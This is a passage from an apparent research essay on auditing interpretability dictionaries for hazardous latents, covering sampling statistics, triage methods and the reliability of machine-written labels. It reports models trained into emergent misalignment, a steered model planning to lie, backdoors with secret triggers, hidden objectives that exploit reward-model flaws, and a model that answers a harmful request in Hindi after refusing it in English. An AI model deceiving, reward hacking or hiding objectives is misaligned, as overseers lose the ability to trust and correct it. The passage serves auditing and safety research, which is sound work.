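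*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that auditors can use a smaller sample if they already have good reason to expect a clean result. It describes clients who balk at paying for 300 inspections, and proposes using other information about an inventory to reduce the number. Inventory auditors usually expect the inventory to comply. That may be reasonable for a well-run warehouse, but a safety auditor who starts by assuming that a model is safe has assumed much of what the audit is supposed to establish.

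The sample would also do little to change an auditor's mind. An auditor who initially thinks the dictionary is equally likely to have 100 hazardous latents or none should still put the probability of 100 at 49.98 percent after 300 deep dives that find no hazards.

Vets face a similar problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free from an infection. They choose a "design prevalence", which is the lowest level they would expect the infection to reach if it were present, and test enough animals that they would be unlikely to miss an infection at that level (reviewed in Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). This is sensible for a contagious disease, because an infection that enters a country usually spreads to more than one animal.

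Hazardous latents don't spread this way, so an auditor has no comparable reason to assume a minimum number. Feature splitting can multiply them as a dictionary grows, but this doesn't make them easier to find by random sampling. Suppose the smallest Sonnet dictionary, with about a million latents, has one hazardous latent, and in the largest dictionary it has split into eleven, as the San Francisco latent did. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hazardous latent, an auditor needs about a million draws from the small dictionary and about eight million from the large one.

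If deep dives into 300 randomly chosen latents find none that are hazardous, the auditor can rule out a widespread problem, because if 1 percent or more of the latents were hazardous, the auditor would very probably have found one. If the auditor does find a hazardous latent in a random sample, this shows that the dictionary contains at least one and gives good reason to suspect that there are many more.

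### When a deep dive misses the hazard

All of this assumes that an investigator who draws a hazardous latent will recognise it. PNNL explicitly makes the equivalent assumption that every sample is correctly classified. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that, before applying the rule of three to a drug trial in which nobody suffered a particular side effect, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

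Let s be the probability that a deep dive on a hazardous latent identifies it as hazardous. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a general formula for imperfect tests. If false alarms are ignored, each draw reveals a hazard with probability vs instead of v, and the upper bound becomes

v ≈ 3/(ns)

Ignoring false alarms is reasonable here because an auditor would investigate any suspected hazard further before reporting it. If investigators recognise half of the hazardous latents they draw, the upper bound on the hazardous share after 300 deep dives that find no hazard rises from 1 percent to 2 percent, or 680,000 latents. If they recognise one in ten, it rises to 10 percent, or 3.4 million.

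Nobody seems to have measured s for deep dives. The experts in *DECODE* faced an easier question, whether a label fits some examples and, if not, why. On the latents that more than one of them judged, their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be. Investigators deciding whether a latent is hazardous would probably disagree at least as much.

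An auditor could estimate s by planting known hazards. For example, they could train a backdoor into a copy of the model, identify the latents responsible, and mix them in with the random draws without telling the investigators. If 20 latents were planted and the investigators caught them all, the 95 percent upper bound on their miss rate would still be about 14 percent, because the sample is small. Planted hazards may also be easier to recognise than ones that arose by accident.

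For hazards that arise only from a combination of harmless latents, s is zero, and a larger sample gives no protection.

### Checking the cheap labels

Random sampling is much more useful for checking machine-written labels, because wrong labels are probably common. In two-phase sampling, which *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes, researchers collect an easy but imperfect measurement for everyone and a laborious but accurate one for a subset. For a dictionary, the easy measurement could be an automatic check of whether each label is right, and the laborious one could be a detailed investigation of a few hundred random latents.

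The simplest way to combine them is the difference estimator, which Mozer traces to survey statistics of the 1970s:

estimated share of correct labels = share that pass the automatic check + average of (deep-dive verdict − automatic verdict) in the sample

Suppose the automatic check passes 70 percent of all the labels in the dictionary. In 400 random deep dives, investigators find 30 labels that passed but are wrong and 10 that failed but are right. The check therefore passed 20 more labels than are correct, which is 5 percent of the sample. Subtracting 5 percentage points from 70 gives an estimate that 65 percent of the dictionary's labels are correct, with a margin of error of about ±3 points. The deep dives alone would give a margin of nearly ±5 points.

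The correction works however bad the automatic check is, as long as the sample is random and the deep dives are accurate. A poor check only removes the gain in precision. But the auditor learns how many labels are wrong, not which ones. About 35 percent of the millions of latents outside the sample would have a wrong label, and any of those labels could mask a hazard.

Leaving out the human review phase can give a badly misleading figure. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents used to test image classifiers. It reports that software for detecting wrong labels put the error rate at 2 to 6 percent, while human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 percent of pages. The software found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. It relied on a model trained on the labels it was checking, so the model had learned some of their mistakes.

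The dictionary-wide figures in *DECODE* would also benefit from a random check, because the classifiers that produced them were trained on latents that were not randomly sampled. One of the experts suggested asking users to verify a random sample of the automatic verdicts. Checking 400 verdicts at two minutes each would take about 13 hours, or two working days. This would be worth doing even though it would test the classifiers only against experts' quick judgements, a lower standard than a deep dive.

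### Dividing the dictionary before sampling

A simple random sample can be wasteful when some parts of the dictionary are more uncertain than others. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the latents into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each one. The auditor then weights each stratum's result by its size to get a figure for the whole dictionary. Stevenson notes that this is more precise than simple random sampling when latents within a stratum are similar and the strata differ.

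An auditor could divide latents by how often they fire, by how much they affect the model's output, or by how confident the automatic check is in their labels. Confidence is the obvious choice for estimating label errors. Suppose half the dictionary has confident labels, of which 5 percent are wrong, and the other half has doubtful labels, of which 50 percent are wrong. A standard rule called Neyman allocation puts more of the sample where the results vary most. It would assign about 120 of 400 deep dives to the confident half and 280 to the doubtful half, which would reduce the margin of error from the ±4.4 points of a simple random sample to ±3.5.

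Stratifying also lets an auditor check small groups that matter. If 1 percent of labels mention deception or sabotage, 400 simple random draws will include about four of them, and the auditor could miss an error rate far higher than in the other labels. Drawing 100 latents from the group would measure its error rate to within about 10 percentage points. Mozer warns against a related mistake, applying one average correction to groups whose errors differ. This biases comparisons between the groups, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

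How often the sampled latents fire can greatly affect the results. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies a model that predicts protein structures. They tested whether latents that recur across training runs are easier to interpret. At first they found no difference, because they had sampled latents that fire often, and almost none of those were clearly interpretable. They then sampled 50 latents from each of three lower frequency bands. Of the 141 suitable for testing, 17 passed, and recurring latents did much better than others. They caution that they chose these bands knowing where the effect was likely to appear. The 12 percent pass rate therefore applies to those bands, not to the whole dictionary. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the bands before seeing any results.

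Stratified sampling can also help find rare hazards if they cluster. Suppose that 90 of the 100 hazardous latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary lie in a stratum holding 1 percent of its latents. Investigating about 11,000 random draws from that stratum would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hazardous latent, and would take 110 person-years instead of 10,000. This saving requires a quick way to tell in advance which 1 percent to search.

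## Choosing latents to investigate by safety relevance

In triage, an auditor makes a quick pass over the whole dictionary and draws up a shortlist of latents to investigate closely. This beats random sampling only if hazardous latents are much more likely than ordinary ones to reach the shortlist. A shortlist's recall is the share of all hazardous latents that it includes, and its precision is the share of its entries that are hazardous. Poor precision wastes labour, but poor recall is worse because nobody will investigate the hazardous latents that the first pass missed.

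Researchers have chosen latents mainly by searching the labels for safety words, comparing activations on contrasting prompts, comparing a model before and after training, or ranking latents by their causal effect on some behaviour.

### Searching the labels

An auditor who already has machine-written labels can search them for words such as "deception", "weapon" and "sabotage", or for terms close in meaning, and read the examples behind each match. The search takes seconds, so nearly all the labour goes into reading the examples.

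Many matches will be harmless. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "treacherous turns", a term for an AI system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. The examples that activate it most strongly include a company that breaks its promises after a takeover, a website that adds advertising once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who goes back on a deal. Any model trained on a lot of text about people will probably have a latent like this.

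Hazards that a search misses are harder to count, but a study from OpenAI allows a rough check. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified ten latents that strongly control whether GPT-4o behaves maliciously. They selected these latents by activation changes and steering, and described them only afterwards. Only two of the ten descriptions mention anything an auditor would be likely to search for, namely toxic speech and satire that encourages unethical schemes. The other eight mention things like sarcasm in fan fiction, understatement, scathing reviews and first-person prose. These may be good summaries of the text that activates the latents, but such summaries need not mention how a latent affects the model's behaviour, so a search for safety words would have missed most of the latents that mattered.

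### Comparing contrasting prompts

An auditor can also write prompts about a hazard and see which latents fire. This was the main method Templeton and colleagues used in 2024. The most active latents on a single prompt often reflected punctuation, grammar or particular words, so the researchers wrote several prompts on a topic and kept the latents that fired on all of them. They often removed any that also fired on "negative" prompts, which lacked the topic. In some cases they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AI systems pretending to be good. They then used labels to get a quick idea of what each remaining latent might represent.

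The researchers found a latent for insecure code by fitting a classifier to the latents' activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. When they set this latent to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. When they raised a latent for secrecy, the model planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user.

Templeton and colleagues cautioned that the existence of such latents should not change anyone's opinion of how dangerous the model is, and that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety. They thought it more important to learn when the latents fire, but even that can be hard to interpret. In one experiment, they asked the model about itself and set aside the latents that also fired on a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness,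 entrapment and ghosts, among other things. They point out that this does not mean the model has malicious goals. It might, for example, use a latent for harmful AI when explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

Nobody knows how many relevant latents their search missed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the safety-relevant latents that Templeton and colleagues listed for their smallest and largest dictionaries. By its count, only 7 of the 22 latents from the smallest dictionary had a counterpart in the list for the largest. The topics without one included phishing, spying and the enrichment of nuclear material. A commenter replied that the lists were probably not exhaustive, and estimated an 80 percent chance of being able to find at least some of the missing latents. Both possibilities are a problem for an auditor, since either the published lists left out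 relevant latents that could have been found, or the larger dictionary had lost topics that the smaller one covered.

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, turned the use of contrasting prompts into a filter that a computer can apply to every latent. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using dictionaries of 20,480 latents. They collected queries about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. In one pair, the description of a shooting game changes from "terrorist organizations" to "enemy forces". With 10,000 such pairs, they calculated two figures for each latent:

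specificity = concept queries on which it fires ÷ all queries, original or rewritten, on which it fires

sensitivity = concept queries on which it fires ÷ all concept queries

A latent passed if its specificity was above 0.75 and its sensitivity above 0.2. Weng and colleagues call these measures precision and recall, but each describes a single latent rather than a shortlist. To pass, a latent had to fire more than three times as often on the original queries as on the rewritten ones, but it could miss almost four-fifths of the originals. Weng and colleagues set the sensitivity threshold low because a latent usually covers only part of a topic.

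The result was a public collection of 1,758 labelled safety-related latents. But how many latents pass depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. For one site in the model, a dictionary that allowed 200 active latents per token had 1,160 safety-related latents, nearly 6 percent of its total. A dictionary of the same size that allowed 1,000 active latents had 264. One that allowed 2,000 had none, even though it reconstructed the activations most accurately. An auditor with only that last dictionary might have wrongly concluded that this part of the model held nothing relevant to these four topics.

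Weng and colleagues also report a saving of 55 percent on scoring labels. They split each query into eight segments and have a language model judge whether each segment should activate the latent, whereas the older method has the model give a value at every token. The resulting scores correlate at 0.8 with the older ones. This cuts the machine time for checking a label but does not reduce the number of latents on the shortlist.

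Latents that pass the filter can still fail to fire when they would be most useful. Three latents that responded to pornographic websites were almost inactive on onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classified it as an adult site. The model also refused a request about child sexual exploitation in English but gave a harmful answer to the same request in Hindi. One of the relevant latents had an activation of 0.62 on the English version and did not fire on the Hindi one. An auditor who tested this latent only in English would have greatly overestimated how reliably it detects such requests.

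The four topics do not include deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it expects to benefit from appearing safe, though Weng and colleagues suggest it as an extension. The method would be much harder to apply there, because removing the word "terrorist" from a sentence is easy, but no small edit reliably turns strategic deception into honesty.

### Comparing a model before and after training

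If a model begins to misbehave after further training, an auditor can look for latents whose activations have changed. Wang and colleagues used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, after they trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. They narrowed down the latents in four steps:

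1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and measured how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million latents had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activations had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, and had a language model grade how malicious the answers were.
4. They adjusted the strength of the steering so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.

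The researchers interpreted latents in detail only after computers had reduced the number by a factor of 210,000, to ten. They used a mixture of manual inspection and machine-written descriptions. They also confirmed that suppressing these ten latents made the retrained models less malicious.

The most powerful latent, called the "toxic persona" latent, fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the experiments. It also gave early warning, because the latent became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

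The change in activation alone would have been a poor guide to which latents mattered. Wang and colleagues rank the latents by how much their activation increased, and the final ten rank between 10th and 573rd. Only four are in the top 100, so an auditor who investigated only the top 100 would have missed the other six.

A ranking by increases also leaves out latents that become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most and reports that reactivating some of them can make a misaligned model behave well again. Many of the most effective ones have little power to make the original model misbehave, so steering that model would not have revealed their importance. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found changes in both directions in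 four open-weight models. Latents for deception, manipulation and sarcasm became more active, while latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant became less so. Steering with single latents produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time in previously well-behaved models.

These studies are good evidence for before-and-after comparison, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could recognise it, and the extra training was brief and narrow. The full training of a commercial assistant changes many things at once, and the harmful changes might not stand out. The method also needs an earlier model that the auditor has some reason to trust, because a hazard already active before the extra training could be just as active afterwards and would not show up as a change.

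### Ranking latents by causal effect

Steering with every latent in turn would reveal which ones affect a behaviour, but it takes too much computing power for a dictionary of two million. Researchers therefore estimate the effects with a method called attribution. For the activation vector x at one token, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate the contribution of latent i to a particular answer as

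−(g · dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction and x̄ is the average activation vector over many prompts. The gradient g gives the rate at which the loss on the answer changes as each entry of x changes. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The first bracket measures how strongly the direction could influence the answer, and the second measures how far the model's activity along that direction is from its average. A latent scores high only if it matters to the answer and is unusually active. Once g has been computed for an answer, scoring millions of latents takes only simple arithmetic.

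To focus on misbehaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected pairs of good and bad answers that one model gave to the same prompts. They subtracted each latent's score for the good answer from its score for the bad one, averaged over the pairs, and took the top 100 latents. They used 35 pairs for a model showing emergent misalignment and 148 for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not. In both cases, this top 100 contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour than a top 100 chosen by activation change, and its latents had a larger average effect.

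The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. GPT-5 described the text that most strongly activates the latent as long-form political argument, so an auditor searching the labels would probably have passed over it. The researchers named it the "provocative" latent after seeing its effect on the model's answers.

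Templeton and colleagues had also found that a latent's activation can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how ablating each latent changed its answer. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution scores were among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with only three of the ten most active latents. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked.

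Attribution can fail when a small change in activation has a very different effect from a large one. In the earlier example of 100 latents that together push the model well past the threshold for a dangerous action, slightly weakening any one of them changes nothing. The gradient would be close to zero, so attribution could give all 100 a negligible score.

Once a computer has found the latents that affect a task, a person may be able to judge all of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising gender, and it largely did. On a balanced set of biographies, its output matched the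 person's gender 87 percent of the time and their profession only 62 percent of the time.

Attribution identified 67 latents that affected the classifier's answers, out of several hundred thousand in the dictionaries. The researchers inspected all 67 and judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promote words associated with women. After they ablated those 55, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent and its agreement with gender fell to 54 percent, close to chance. Retraining the edited classifier on the original biased data raised its accuracy on profession to 93 percent, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

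At two minutes per latent, inspecting 67 latents would take a little over two hours. Marks and colleagues only had to decide whether each latent was relevant to the task, which requires much less evidence than a detailed investigation. They also knew which bias they had built into the data, but their method does not depend on this. A person who did not expect a gender bias could still notice that a latent for women's names is irrelevant to classifying people by profession.

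A simpler method ranks latents by how often a classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that can do this. Five PhD students each spent 30 minutes using the tool to explore a dictionary of 6,144 latents, and generally found the rankings helpful. For some latents with high error rates, however, they could not tell whether the classifier or the reference answers were wrong. The tool also cannot show whether a latent caused the errors.

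### What a shortlist saves and what it misses

The table gives the labour, in person-years, of investigating shortlists of several sizes. Twenty hours is the earlier estimate for a typical latent, and 100 hours is the earlier estimate for a contested concept. Ten hours is an optimistic figure for latents similar enough to share some tests.

| Shortlist | Latents | 10 hours each | 20 hours each | 100 hours each |
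|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the largest Sonnet dictionary | 34,000 | 170 | 340 | 1,700 |
| All safety-related latents from Weng and colleagues | 1,758 | 9 | 18 | 88 |
| Candidates that Wang and colleagues steered | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Top 100 by attribution | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Latents that Marks and colleagues inspected | 67 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The largest of these shortlists would take 340 person-years to investigate. That is a thousandth of the 340,000 needed for the whole Sonnet dictionary, but it would still occupy a team of 100 for more than three years. Flagging as little as 0.1 percent of the dictionary may also be difficult. The filter that Weng and colleagues used flagged 6 percent of one of their own dictionaries. At that rate, about two million latents would remain in the Sonnet dictionary, which would take 10,000 person-years at ten hours each. The share would probably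 be lower in a general dictionary, however, because theirs were trained on text about the four topics.

An auditor could shorten the list by adding a quick human check. Spending two minutes on each of the 34,000 latents would take just over half a person-year. If the reviewers kept a tenth of them, deep dives at ten hours each would take 17 person-years instead of 170. But each stage can miss some hazardous latents. If the automatic filter and the reviewers each keep 90 percent of the hazardous latents they see, only 81 percent reach a deep dive.

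The number of hazards that never reach the shortlist is

hazards missed = (1 − recall) × hazards present

If there are 100 hazardous latents and the filter has a recall of 90 percent, the auditor misses ten. If investigators recognise only half of the hazardous latents they study, the auditor misses 55 in total. To have a 95 percent chance of shortlisting all 100, the auditor would need a recall of about 99.95 percent, assuming the filter catches or misses each latent independently. Under the same assumption, the chance of catching all of just five hazardous latents with a recall of 90 percent is only 59 percent.

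Finding at least one hazard is much easier. If 90 of the 100 hazards are among the 34,000 shortlisted latents, a random sample of about 1,100 from the shortlist has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Deep dives on that sample, at 20 hours each, would take 11 person-years, compared with 10,000 person-years for random sampling from the whole dictionary. Triage therefore greatly helps an auditor show that a hazard exists, but it is much less useful for supporting a claim that there are none.

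All of these calculations assume a value for recall, which is very hard to measure. Planting hazards in a copy of the model would show only how well the first pass finds hazards like the planted ones. Deep dives into a few hundred randomly chosen rejected latents would not be enough to measure recall either, because they could miss rare hazards.

### The circularity objection

Critics can object that triage assumes some of the knowledge an audit is supposed to provide. An auditor who selects latents by label inherits any mistakes in the labels. One who writes prompts about hazards or studies known misbehaviour will tend to find latents related to problems people have already thought of.

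Selecting latents by their effects answers the objection to labels because it doesn't use them, so a mislabelled latent is as likely to be selected as a correctly labelled one. The provocative latent, for example, reached the top of its ranking because of its effect on the model's answers, despite its unpromising description.

This does not answer the objection about unknown behaviour. To calculate attribution scores, Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed examples of the model misbehaving. If a model misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase that no tester has tried, there are no such examples to analyse.

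Some evidence may weaken the objection. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the 44 test prompts, measuring activation changes only on the data used for the extra training. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A person could read the examples for 100 latents in an afternoon, but would have to realise that a latent for sarcasm might be dangerous. The later steps, in which the researchers measured the effect of steering, still relied on a test for known misbehaviour, and the researchers say they do not know how well a search would work without such a test.

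A latent found through one kind of misbehaviour may also help detect another. The toxic persona latent was more active in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on their main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the two kinds of misbehaviour may be closely related.

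Marks and colleagues went further and had a computer choose the behaviours. It grouped passages of ordinary text by similarities in the model's internal activity, then found the latents that affected the model's predictions in each group. This produced thousands of circuits, and at roughly two hours each, a person could annotate 1,000 in a year. The method would still miss behaviour that never occurs in the sampled text, and the researchers describe evaluating these groups as an open problem.

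The most relevant tests are audits in which the investigators do not know what they are looking for. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the automatic grader used in training, even where those scores were flawed. Three of the teams succeeded. According to United Nations University, latents helped them find training documents about the grader's biases, even when searching the documents by meaning had failed. The latents worked as an index to the training data, so they were useful without investigating each one fully.

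Anthropic later released an open copy of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs failed to reveal the objective, but a latent related to reinforcement learning offered a clue. Anthropic says that methods from the original exercise informed its later audits of production models, though those audits do not necessarily depend on dictionaries. For example, the tool described earlier from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 turns activations directly into written explanations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent succeeded at the original challenge 42 percent of the time.

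A larger set of tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave a less favourable result. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. To uncover the behaviour, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model, use one additional tool, and then make ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many different openings for the target model to continue. A sparse autoencoder gave it little benefit on any type of model.

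This is discouraging, but the agent had only basic triage. The tool ran 50 generic prompts, collected the 50 most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens where those latents had no common theme. It did not use contrasting prompts, compare the model with an earlier version, or estimate the latents' effects. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to make good use of tools that surfaced relevant evidence. Their models and the original Llama 3.3 70B are public, so other researchers could compare latents before and after the hidden training. They could then count how many of the 14 behaviours they can identify from the 100 latents that changed most.

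## How far short machine-written labels can be trusted

Any shortlist an auditor draws up will leave out nearly every latent in a large dictionary. If machine-written labels were reliable enough, the auditor could read the labels for the remaining latents. The last premise of the pessimistic argument, that no procedure that takes less labour gives the same assurance, would then be false.

### Writing a label and scoring it

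Researchers first used machine-written labels on neurons. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 was active, and asked it for a short explanation. Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to latents and released their code as a library called Delphi. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of varied text and record where each latent fires.
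2. Show a second language model 40 passages on which the latent fires, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. Ask it for a concise description.
3. Give this label to a scoring model along with new passages, and test how well it can predict where the latent fires.

Bills and colleagues scored their explanations by simulation. A scoring model predicts how active the neuron will be at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so Paulo and colleagues introduced several tests that need less, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scoring model receives a mixture of passages and picks out those on which the latent should fire. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether they are the right ones. A label that names the right words but the wrong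 context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to use both.

Writing the labels is cheaper than scoring them, at about $200 per million latents. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring a million labels on 100 passages each.

| Scoring method | Tokens read per latent | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $5,900 | $55,000 |
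| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, put the price of detection or fuzzing much lower, at $125 per million latents with GPT-4o mini, but that covers only five test passages per latent.

Nobody seems to have published a newer price for the whole pipeline. Language model prices change quickly, but the estimates are easy to update:

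dollars per million latents ≈ tokens per latent × price in dollars per million tokens

At 10 cents per million tokens, detection and fuzzing together would cost about $3,700 per million latents, plus a little for the scoring model's answers.

Even at the older prices, labelling all 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary with Llama, and scoring each label by both detection and fuzzing, would cost about $440,000. The earlier estimate for 20-hour investigations of the same latents by people was $48 billion. An auditor could therefore spend many times more on each label if that made the labels more trustworthy.

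Using a stronger model to write the labels may not help much on its own. Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than labels by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to labels written by a person. Today's models are much stronger and may detect patterns that those models missed, but no model can describe behaviour that is absent from the passages it is given.

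### A perfect score for a wrong label

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label for it can be too narrow ("the word 'stop' after 'don't'") or too broad ("the word 'stop'"). Adding some invented numbers to this example shows how both labels can pass a detection test.

Suppose the test uses 100 passages on which the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random passages on which it does not. A common score is balanced accuracy:

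(share of firing passages accepted + share of other passages rejected) ÷ 2

Suppose also that "won't stop" accounts for the weakest tenth of the activations. With the narrow label, the scoring model accepts the 90 passages containing "don't stop" and rejects the ten containing "won't stop". It also rejects all the random passages, so the label scores (0.9 + 1) ÷ 2, or 95 percent. If the test had used only the strongest activations, the label would have scored 100 percent.

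The broad label does even better, with a perfect score. The scoring model accepts all 100 firing passages and can easily reject all the random ones, because they seldom contain the word "stop". But suppose that in a large body of text, "stop" appears 10,000 times and follows "don't" or "won't" in only 500 of those cases. Then 95 percent of the label's predictions that the latent would fire would be wrong.

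Rare activations are harder still to catch. If one in every 10,000 of the latent's activations is on a secret trigger phrase, a sample of 100 firing passages has a 99 percent chance of containing none of these. If one did appear and the scoring model rejected it, an otherwise perfect label would still score 99.5 percent, and nobody would investigate it because of that score.

The problem with weak activations also appears in real tests. When Paulo and colleagues generated labels from only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and good at ruling out text on which the latent did not fire, but their accuracy fell sharply on weaker activations. Labels generated from the whole range of activations were more accurate on the weaker ones, but some were too vague to be informative. Paulo and colleagues also expect their method to do badly on latents that depend on more than 32 tokens of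 context. These could include some that track a plan or a deception over a long conversation.

The choice of text also affects how many latents can be labelled, because the labelling model needs examples of text on which a latent fires. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never fired on the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues sampled. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 percent never fired.

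### When a latent fails to fire

Detection starts from the latent's own activations, so, like a page of examples, it gives little information about sensitivity. In the test by Tian and colleagues described earlier, 82 of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores (the cut-off was 0.9 out of 1) fired on half or fewer of the passages written to resemble their own examples. An auditor looking only at scores would have no reason to distrust those 82. They make up only 6 percent of the group, but the test left out latents that fire rarely.

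Across the latents tested, the interpretability score correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24). Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Auditors most need to rely on labels in the larger dictionaries, where latents miss more of the text they should activate on.

Tian and colleagues left machine-written labels out of their process because, in early experiments, including them in the instructions for generating new passages made the passages less likely to activate the latent. They think this happened because some labels were too general. When EleutherAI asked a model to write passages from the label alone, the passages for a significant fraction of 300 labels did not activate the corresponding latent.

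One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specialised latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to track words beginning with S and identified them with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

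To test whether this second latent also carried information about the first letter, they asked the model which letter "short" begins with and ablated latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other. They then removed the part of its direction that corresponded to "starts with S" and repeated the experiment, and the effect disappeared. So the latent passed information to the rest of the model about the letter S as well as about the word.

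Training encourages this arrangement because it penalises the total size of the activations. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 on the word "short". Two separate latents would need a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller if the "starts with S" latent stays inactive.

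An auditor who read the sensible labels "words beginning with S" and "the word 'short'" would still have the wrong idea of how the model stores the first letter of "short". In the same way, a latent labelled "deception" might not fire on insurance fraud because a fraud latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They think they probably underestimated it, because they counted only cases where the general latent was completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated.

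Better training may reduce absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty for spreading one concept over several similar latents, which lowered absorption without making reconstruction worse. An auditor would still have to test important latents for it, because a lower average rate does not show that any particular latent is free of absorption.

### Labels that describe the wrong thing

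Most labels describe the text that activates a latent, but an auditor often wants to know what the latent makes the model do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance and, when active, promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest that the latent helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so a label based on either fact alone would be misleading.

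One study tested whether labels predict a latent's effect by steering the model three times, once with the labelled latent and twice with other latents chosen at random. A judge model then read the label and tried to pick out the text produced by steering with the labelled latent. For one set of Gemma 2 latents, the judge chose correctly 49 percent of the time using labels based on activating text, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Labels based on the tokens that a latent promotes raised this to about 57 percent, but they were worse at predicting which text would activate the latent.

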